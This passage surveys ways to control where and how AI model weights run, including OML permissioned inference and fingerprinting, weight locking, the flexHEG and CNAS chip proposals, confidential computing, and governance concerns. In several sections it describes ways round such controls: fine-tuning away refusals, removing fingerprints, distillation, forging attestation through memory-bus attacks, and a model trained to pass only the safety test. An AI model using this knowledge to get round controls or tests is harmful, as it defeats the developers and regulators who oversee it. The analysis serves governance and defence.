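The locks above let an authorised person or device use a model as often as they like. In *OML*, Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) propose that the owner should approve each use, even though the model runs on somebody else's computer. The name stands for open-access (anyone may download the model), monetizable (the owner can charge for every answer) and loyal (the model works well only when its use follows the owner's rules).

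Suppose a clinic wants to ask the assistant a question, x. It sends the company a short code, h(x), calculated from the question. If the company approves, it uses its secret key to produce a permission pₓ that is valid only for that question. The clinic then runs the model on its own computer with x and pₓ.

Cheng and colleagues set three conditions, writing M for the original model, M_oml for the protected one and d for the difference between two answers:

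- With a valid permission, d(M_oml(x, pₓ), M(x)) ≤ ε_utility, so the answer is almost as good as the original.
- With an invalid one, the difference is greater than ε_robust, which is itself larger than ε_utility.
- Running the protected model takes at most 1 + ε_overhead times as long.

An attacker who can see the whole protected model and has collected some valid permissions should also be unable to build a copy that needs no permission, or to forge a permission for a new question.

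If the program just checks that the permission is valid before running the model, the person running the program can delete the check, as they can with Stable Diffusion's image filter. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the check has to be mixed so deeply into the model's calculations that removing it would destroy the model.

Even that would not give perfect protection. They prove that no scheme can hold out against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers, because the answers alone eventually reveal what the model does. They also estimate how many are enough. An attacker can copy the model to within an average squared error of ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after collecting

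N ≥ C · (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

answers. In this formula, d measures the complexity of the model and C is a constant. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of answers. In the example with four weights, two answers were enough because only two numbers were missing.

Cheng and colleagues infer that an owner must limit the number of answers it authorises. The formula gives a number that is enough for copying, but an attacker may need fewer, so staying below it doesn't guarantee safety. Several customers could also pool their answers. A hospital that used the assistant all day would build up a large collection without intending to copy anything.

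### Ways to build OML

Cheng and colleagues prove that indistinguishability obfuscation, an ideal form of program scrambling, would make OML possible, but this method is far too slow to use. They also compare several more practical constructions.

| Construction | How it enforces permission | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Software obfuscation | Hides the check inside scrambled code | A skilled person can eventually find and remove it |
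| Trusted execution environment | Decrypts and runs the model in protected hardware, after checking the permission | Users need suitable hardware and must trust its maker |
| Homomorphic encryption | Runs the model on encrypted data, and only the owner can decrypt the answer | Often 1,000 to 100,000 times slower |
| Melange | Protects a small part with hardware or encryption and obfuscates the rest | Only as strong as the parts chosen |
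| OML 1.0 | Detects unauthorised use with fingerprints | Doesn't prevent the use |

Homomorphic encryption gives the strongest guarantee, but an answer that normally takes two seconds would take over half an hour at the lower end of that range. Melange tries to reduce the cost by protecting only a few layers. A thief would then have to refit those layers from authorised answers, at a cost of

price per answer × number of answers + cost of training.

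If the company charged one cent per answer and a thief needed a million of them, the answers alone would cost $10,000. Raising the price would make theft more expensive, but honest customers would have to pay it too.

The first four constructions also remove one of the main reasons to run a model locally. If the owner has to approve every question, the clinic needs a connection to the owner and can't keep using the model if the owner goes out of business.

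### OML 1.0

OML 1.0, the version Cheng and colleagues consider ready to use, doesn't lock the model. A company that wants to offer the model to the public signs a licence, pays a deposit and promises to request permission for every question its customers ask. It receives a copy containing secret fingerprints, which are planted replies to particular prompts. Inspectors posing as customers send those prompts. If the model gives the planted reply and there is no record of a permission, the company loses its deposit.

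A company that fails to report only a small share of its customers' questions is still likely to be caught. If it leaves out a fraction α of them and the inspectors test n working fingerprints, its chance of escaping detection is (1 − α)ⁿ. With 1,024 fingerprints, a company that leaves out 1.4% of questions has less than a one in a million chance. This holds only if the company can't recognise or remove the fingerprints. In the designers' own experiments on a model with 7 billion weights, 712 of 1,024 survived routine fine-tuning. Nasery, one of the designers, later helped to show that deliberate removal is a bigger threat.

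With the deposit, the owner doesn't have to go to court and prove a financial loss, as they would under an ordinary licence. But the deposit affects only companies that signed up. Someone with a leaked copy has paid no deposit, and the copy works just as well without permission.

The designers acknowledge in their paper that OML 1.0 provides openness and payment but not loyalty, the part that would enforce the owner's rules. Cheng's (2025) slides about the project, *OML*, add that private use goes undetected and that an owner can't withdraw access once a company has the model. Cheng also argues that payment after the fact is inadequate in dangerous cases because "harm cannot be monetized".

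### Copying by authorised users

A lock on the weights protects against people without the key. Unlocking an AdaLoc model restores the original weights, and if this happens in the phone's ordinary memory, an authorised user can copy them and use the copy without a key. The owner cannot take the copy back, a point Cheng makes about OML 1.0 that also applies here.

AdaLoc's designers reply that the key should stay in a trusted execution environment, which would do the calculations that involve the missing weights. They say these environments typically have about 10 megabytes of memory. For an assistant with 3 billion weights, a 5% key would contain 150 million weights and need 300 megabytes, even at two bytes each. The designers suggest a smaller key where memory is short, but in their experiments keys below 5% worked well only on simpler tasks. Newer research systems that give language models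 more protected memory could ease this constraint.

The designers also suggest changing the key with each update, so that a leaked key won't open later versions, though it would still open old copies. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* recommends giving each device its own credentials with limited authority. These would help the owner stop supplying updates to a dishonest customer, but they wouldn't disable a model the customer had already unlocked and copied.

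Protected hardware doesn't prevent distillation either. A user who can't read the key can still collect the model's answers and train another model on them. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* distinguishes copying a locked model from recovering usable weights and from continuing to query the device, and warns that a lock may stop only the copying.

### Authorised users and forbidden purposes

A key controls who can run a model but not what they use it for. The company could vet its customers and give keys only to hospitals that promise not to use the assistant for diagnosis. But once a hospital had a key, the assistant would work equally well for diagnosing patients and for writing appointment letters.

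OML comes closer to controlling what the model is used for, because the model's owner has to approve each question. Cheng and colleagues say this could enforce safety rules before the model runs. But they also suggest that h(x) could be a cryptographic commitment, a code that reveals nothing about the question. The owner then couldn't read the questions it approved, so it could limit how many a clinic asked but not what they were about. If the clinic sent its questions in readable form, the owner could refuse requests for a diagnosis, but the clinic would lose the privacy that led it to run the model locally.

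The company could also lock particular abilities. *Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) trains adapters that make a model refuse a whole subject, such as mathematics or coding, unless the customer has paid for it. The locked models refused every request in those subjects, and attempts to get around the lock succeeded less than 5% of the time. The company could lock diagnosis for everyone except approved clinics. However, Locket is designed for chatbots on a provider's own servers, where customers can't access the weights. On a phone, somebody who extracted the model could probably remove the refusals by fine-tuning, as people have done with other trained refusals.

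Authorised updates create a similar risk. AdaLoc lets an authorised user adapt the model by changing its most influential neurons. Like any other fine-tuning, this could weaken the model's refusals. A software firm with permission to update the assistant could train it to give diagnoses while the lock still kept everyone else out.

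## Encrypted weights on trusted hardware: the flexHEG proposal

A customer with the key to a locked model can retrain it, and may be able to copy the unlocked weights. In a stricter design, the developer encrypts the whole model and only a chip that enforces the developer's rules can decrypt it, so the customer never gets readable weights. Any fine-tuning would have to happen on that chip, which could block it or set conditions.

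The most detailed proposal for such a chip is flexHEG, short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee". A memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), outlined the idea, and a three-part report commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency, followed in April 2025. The designers mainly want to help rival states verify agreements about AI, and their target is expensive data-centre chips, not phones. But *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* also proposes "controlled deployment", which is close to what the company with the small assistant needs. A customer could run the model privately on its own hardware but could not extract the weights or remove the safeguards.

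### From an encrypted file to an answer

Suppose a hospital wants to run the assistant on its own server, which has flexHEG chips. The company agrees, on condition that the assistant gives no diagnoses and nobody retrains it without permission. No such system exists yet, but the flexHEG reports describe most of the parts, which could work together as follows.

The process starts with attestation. Each chip holds a private key that never leaves it, and the manufacturer publishes the matching public key. The hospital's chip uses the private key to sign a statement of its identity, the software it is running and the rules it enforces. The company checks the signature against the public key. If the hospital had installed software without the approved safeguards, the statement would show this, and the company would send nothing.

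The company has already encrypted the model with a random key. If the statement is in order, it releases that key, encrypted with the public key of the hospital's chip so that only this chip can recover it. Somebody who copies the encrypted model and the encrypted key from the hospital's disk can't read either of them.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a similar exchange between chips that work on the same job. Each chip creates a key for the data it sends and encrypts that key separately for every approved recipient. To check which recipients are approved, it can ask an outside authority or consult a table stored on the device. Asking the authority reveals which chips are working together, while the table keeps this private. With either method, somebody who breaks into one chip can read whatever other chips send to it.

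Encrypting all this traffic takes computing power. Petrie and Aarne estimate about 75 operations per byte, and an Nvidia H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. Encrypting B bytes a second would therefore use a share of the chip's capacity equal to

75 × B / (1.98 × 10¹⁵).

The share is about 0.5% for traffic to the wider network, which runs at 128 billion bytes a second. It rises to 3% for the fast links between neighbouring chips and 11% for the chip's exchanges with its own memory. The designers would put the memory inside the same sealed enclosure as the chip, where its traffic needs encryption less.

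Once the model is running, a nurse asks it why a patient has had a rash and a fever for three days. The request passes through the guarantee processor, a small separate processor between the AI chip and the outside world. This processor would probably be too weak to judge medical questions itself, but the company could approve only a software package in which a classifier checks every answer, and the processor could confirm that the package is unaltered. Unlike Stable Diffusion's image filter, this classifier would be hard to delete, because the chip would not decrypt the model for a program that lacked it. The check also happens inside the hospital, so the company never sees the question.

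Later, the hospital's engineers try to fine-tune the assistant on patient records. Their training program is not on the approved list, so the guarantee processor blocks the job. The company could also allow some training. FlexHEG chips would produce "receipts", signed records of which data went into a result and how the chips processed it, so a retrained assistant would carry proof of its origin. A rule could then require the new version to pass a safety test before it answers anyone. This would protect less than blocking the job, because a developer can train a model to behave well only on the test. The flexHEG designers call this a very difficult open problem.

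If the company permits the training, the hospital may want to use the result at a second site. The chip encrypts the changed weights before they leave it, so that only named chips at the second site can decrypt them. Those chips enforce the same rules. The engineers could post the encrypted file on Hugging Face, but nobody else could run it.

As long as the hardware works, fine-tuning cannot remove these rules because they are not in the weights, and anyone who extracts the weights gets only an encrypted file. The hospital could still collect the assistant's answers and train another model on them using ordinary chips. Anyone who defeats the hardware on a single server gets a readable copy that they can fine-tune and share like any open-weight model.

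### The guarantee processor and the enclosure

The guarantee processor must be simple enough for outsiders to inspect. The designers want its plans and software to be open source, so that a government or company that distrusts the manufacturer can look for backdoors. Petrie and Aarne suggest that inspectors could compare the published design with scans of randomly chosen chips, or that each device could contain three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority.

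A secure enclosure protects both this processor and the AI chip from physical tampering. There are two main kinds. A tamper-evident enclosure leaves lasting signs of a break-in for an inspector to find. A tamper-responsive enclosure reacts immediately. For example, it might contain a fine electrical mesh whose properties change when somebody cuts or drills through it. Sensors detect the change and erase the secret keys. They could also permanently disable the chip, perhaps with a voltage surge.

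Tamper evidence may be enough for a treaty, because a state that expects inspectors to catch it cheating has a reason not to. It is much less useful for keeping weights secret, because an inspector who finds a broken seal can't retrieve a model that somebody has already copied. The company would therefore need an enclosure that erases the keys before anyone can reach them.

Such an enclosure is difficult to build around an AI chip. A recent Nvidia chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the barrier without giving an attacker a way in. The sensors need a battery to keep working when somebody unplugs the server. Repairs are also a problem, because nobody should be able to open the enclosure after the manufacturer seals it.

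The guarantee processor could enforce many kinds of rules. The 2024 memo listed limits on the computing used to train a model, mandatory tests during large training runs, licences that expire, and weights that work only on specific devices. The 2025 report adds limits on where a chip may operate. A licence could cover everything the chip does or only certain actions, such as training a very large model. Chips might also stop working unless they installed an update about every three months. These updates would let the designers repair flaws and change the rules.

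### What remains unbuilt

According to the memo, a concerted effort could produce convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power use, which is far from a sealed chip that enforces rules. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) places flexHEG-style metering of computation among ideas that are plausible but lack working prototypes.

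Deployment would take years even after the design was finished. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all the leading chips. Older chips would then stay useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. A quicker option is to replace the network card in existing servers with one that contains a guarantee processor, since data travelling between servers already passes through that card. But an attacker could more easily separate an added part from the AI chip than one built into it.

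Some usage checks may never work automatically. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives the example of a model that searches software for security flaws. The chip performs the same computation whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. Similarly, if a nurse asked a medical question, a classifier could recognise a list of symptoms but couldn't tell whether the nurse was treating a patient or preparing an exam.

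### A simpler licence for the chip

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington national security think tank CNAS, proposes a more modest device. Every high-performance data-centre AI chip would contain a security module that checks for up-to-date software and, where required, a current operating licence. If the check failed, the module would stop the chip from working. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically, much as software companies renew product keys.

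The main purpose is to enforce export controls. If smugglers took a chip to a country where it was banned, the authority could decline to renew its licence. CNAS notes that AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA already sell chips with many of the necessary features, and that similar features stop people from installing unauthorised apps on iPhones. It estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough. In the meantime, manufacturers could add an early version to some exported chips through a software update.

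This kind of licence controls who may use a chip, but doesn't by itself control which models the chip runs. With a valid licence, the hospital's engineers could fine-tune any model whose weights they could read. CNAS suggests that the approved software could also enforce limits on use and provide attestation, which would bring the module closer to flexHEG.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes another version, in which the manufacturer spreads up to 10,000 security blocks across a chip instead of relying on a single sealed enclosure. Each block checks licences and counts down an allowance of computation. With fewer than 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up at most 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks instead of one processor, but each block would be physically exposed.

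### Confidential computing today

Companies can already buy a weaker form of this protection, called confidential computing. It runs a program inside a trusted execution environment, encrypts the program's data in memory and provides attestation. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that cloud companies sell it mainly to customers who don't want the cloud operator to see their data. A developer can use the same technology to hide weights from the customer who owns the server.

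At first it worked only on general-purpose processors, which are slow for AI. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites tests in which graphics chips were on average 12 times faster. A model with 1.5 billion weights still produced about 26 tokens a second inside a protected processor, much faster than people read, so a small assistant might be usable this way.

NVIDIA then extended the protection to AI chips with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025). Customers don't have to change their programs to use it. But *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reports that the system is proprietary and so complex that outside researchers struggle to examine it. FlexHEG's designers want an open design so that people who distrust the manufacturer can check it.

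Some closed models now run on customers' premises. In April 2025 Google and NVIDIA announced that organisations would be able to run Gemini models in their own data centres, on NVIDIA chips with confidential computing. Ordinary online model services have been slower to adopt confidential computing. Ansari reviewed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock in May 2026 and found that none let customers verify through the model service itself that an answer came from a protected environment. Ansari attributes this to product decisions, since the technology is available.

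| | Confidential computing | CNAS's licensing module | flexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Which software receives the key to a protected model | Whether the chip may run | What the chip may do with each model |
| Effect on the hospital's fine-tuning job | The job can't read the protected weights | None, if the licence is valid | The chip refuses it or sets conditions |
| Protection from an owner with tools | Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks | Needs further work | Sealed enclosure that erases keys |
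| Availability | On sale | 18 months to 4 years of development | Years from wide use |

Confidential computing doesn't stop a machine's owner from running other software on it. This is a minor problem for a company that wants to protect one model, because the company can withhold the key from any software it hasn't approved. But a government that wants to restrict everything a chip does needs broader control, so flexHEG puts the guarantee processor in the path of all the chip's data.

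### Physical attacks in 2025

In October 2025 researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that defeated current trusted execution environments from Intel and AMD. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* notes that companies sell these environments as a way to protect data on machines the customer doesn't control. The attack used control of the server's operating system and a small, cheap device connected to the server's memory. Two attacks published earlier that year had worked only on an older type of memory.

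Besides reading secrets, the researchers produced a false attestation that described impossible software and still passed at Intel's highest level of trust, according to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Attestation for NVIDIA's AI chips depends on the protected environment of the main processor beside them, and SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that their attack broke this attestation too.

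If the hospital's server could falsely attest that it was running the approved software, a company that releases keys on the basis of attestation would send it the key. The hospital would then have the weights, and the company might never find out.

In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD confirms that the attack succeeded but plans no mitigation, because physical attacks are outside what its product is meant to resist. Intel took the same position. According to the forum post, a software update could not fix Intel's memory encryption.

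That position is easier to defend for a cloud data centre, where guards and cameras keep most people away from the servers. It does little to reassure a developer whose model runs on a customer's premises, because the customer has the server and plenty of time to attack it. CNAS had warned in 2024 that commercial versions of these technologies generally weren't designed to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

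FlexHEG's enclosure would contain the memory as well as the chip, so an attacker would have to get through it before attaching anything to either. Some evidence suggests that good enclosures work. Petrie and Aarne counted four security devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard, and knew of no public break of any of them, although somebody had broken an older IBM model. But these devices are much smaller than an AI server and produce much less heat. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

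### Ansari's ratings of controls on running models

Ansari's *Beyond Training*, from September 2026, compares twenty such controls, of which six monitor how people use a model, seven verify claims about it and seven enforce limits. Fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products. Attested computation in a trusted execution environment is not one of the fifteen, but Ansari expects that providers could offer it within two or three years.

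Fine-tuning can remove rules held in the weights while leaving outside controls in place, such as a provider's power to suspend an account. Attestation instead reveals that the model has changed. Ansari rates it adequate against a moderately capable fine-tuner, who can't run a modified model undetected in the approved environment.

The mechanisms are much weaker against a state that runs models on its own infrastructure. Ansari rates seventeen as inadequate in this case and three as partly effective: attestation, signed records of a model's actions, and rate limits. Most of the seventeen fail because they depend on an honest company running the servers. Attestation still helps somewhat because signatures are hard to forge, but a state might steal a manufacturer's signing keys or compromise the system that checks signatures.

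These are one author's ratings, and the second rater checked only how ready seven of the mechanisms were, not how well they resist fine-tuners or states. Attestation scores better against a moderately capable fine-tuner than against a less capable one, which is hard to explain. The paper didn't rate local deployment separately, so its ratings don't directly apply to the hospital's server, let alone to a phone.

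Ansari concludes that models that run without a provider have to be controlled through the hardware. According to the earlier paper on hardware, the opportunity to do this may not last. A few companies now make nearly all advanced AI chips, so a few governments could require new features in them. But developing those features could take up to four years and deploying them widely another four, and by then chip production may be less concentrated.

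### Hardware control as an alternative to withholding weights

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that such hardware could help keep weights widely available. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer graphics chips. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's measured AI supercomputing performance. Most countries can't train an advanced model, so downloading and adapting one is among their few ways to build AI services without depending on a foreign company.

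In Gomes's view, withholding weights would leave these countries more dependent and push some users towards smuggled chips or suppliers with less oversight. US prosecutors uncovered one network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months. Gomes would therefore let weights spread and put the safeguards in the chips that run them. The proposal starts with three rules:

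- Chips keep a signed record of every training run above a set amount of computation.
- The most capable models run only as attested copies, so that nobody can duplicate them without permission.
- Chips report at intervals that they are following the rules, and lose some of their abilities if they don't.

The first rule would not cover the small-scale fine-tuning that removes refusals. Gomes criticises European rules for not covering such small changes, but a threshold high enough to exempt ordinary users would probably exempt these changes too.

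The second rule makes users depend on whoever approves the hardware, who can also stop approving it. A model tied to attested copies therefore doesn't fit Gomes's own definition of an open-weight model, whose users don't continue to depend on a central provider. A hospital in Brazil might still prefer a locked model on its own server to an online service abroad, since its patients' data would stay in the building, but it would have less freedom than with an open-weight model today.

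### Older chips and models already released

New rules can't be applied to most chips already in use. Gomes accepts this but compares the situation to the international phase-out of ozone-damaging chemicals, which let old equipment stay in use for years while new production met stricter standards. As old AI chips wear out, governed ones would replace them.

The comparison works less well for the models. A downloaded file of weights does not wear out as chips do, and small models run on ordinary computers that no one proposes to seal. The flexHEG designers acknowledge that their chips could govern only the most computing-intensive AI, and that restricting very small computations is largely futile. If the small assistant's weights leaked once, hardware rules in data centres would do almost nothing to control it.

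Protecting a new model and controlling one that is already public also require very different powers. The developer of a new model only has to withhold the key from unapproved chips, and customers can decide whether to accept those terms. To control a public model, someone would have to make every powerful chip check everything it runs, including work by people who never agreed to any licence. The objections about privacy and power therefore apply much more strongly to controlling public models.

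### Privacy and the power to set rules

The flexHEG designers originally wanted chips that enforced rules without reporting anything. They now think this is probably unrealistic, at least at first. Some rules are too vague for a chip to check alone, and nobody could trust an untested enclosure without occasional inspections. Inspectors would need a register of who owns each chip and where it is. Verification could still reveal less than an ordinary audit, for example by confirming only that a company stayed below a limit.

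*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that governments could use carelessly designed chips for surveillance or to suppress legitimate activity, and that companies could use them to enforce their own terms of service. Some customers have bought NVIDIA's cheaper gaming chips in large numbers to train AI, in breach of its terms, and a chip that monitored its own use could help NVIDIA stop them. This would make the licence clause much harder to ignore, without a court deciding whether the clause was fair.

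FlexHEG leaves open who would set the rules. It could be the chip's owner, a single government or a group of states. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* acknowledges that whoever controls the guarantees could very easily gain great power over how people use the chips. In June 2026 an export-licence demand from the US government led Anthropic to switch off two models on its own servers. A government could use expiring hardware licences to shut down models running inside foreign hospitals too.

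The designers suggest requiring several major states to approve every rule, so that no one government could use the system for its own ends. Gomes would also have regional bodies such as the African Union and Mercosur carry out the checks, so that richer countries didn't control them alone. Another safeguard is a basic set of permitted uses that would continue even after a licence expired, which the designers compare to a bill of rights. The hospital could then keep running an approved version of the assistant whatever happened between governments. But if that version turned out to have a dangerous flaw, nobody could withdraw or correct the permission, and the hospital could go on using it.
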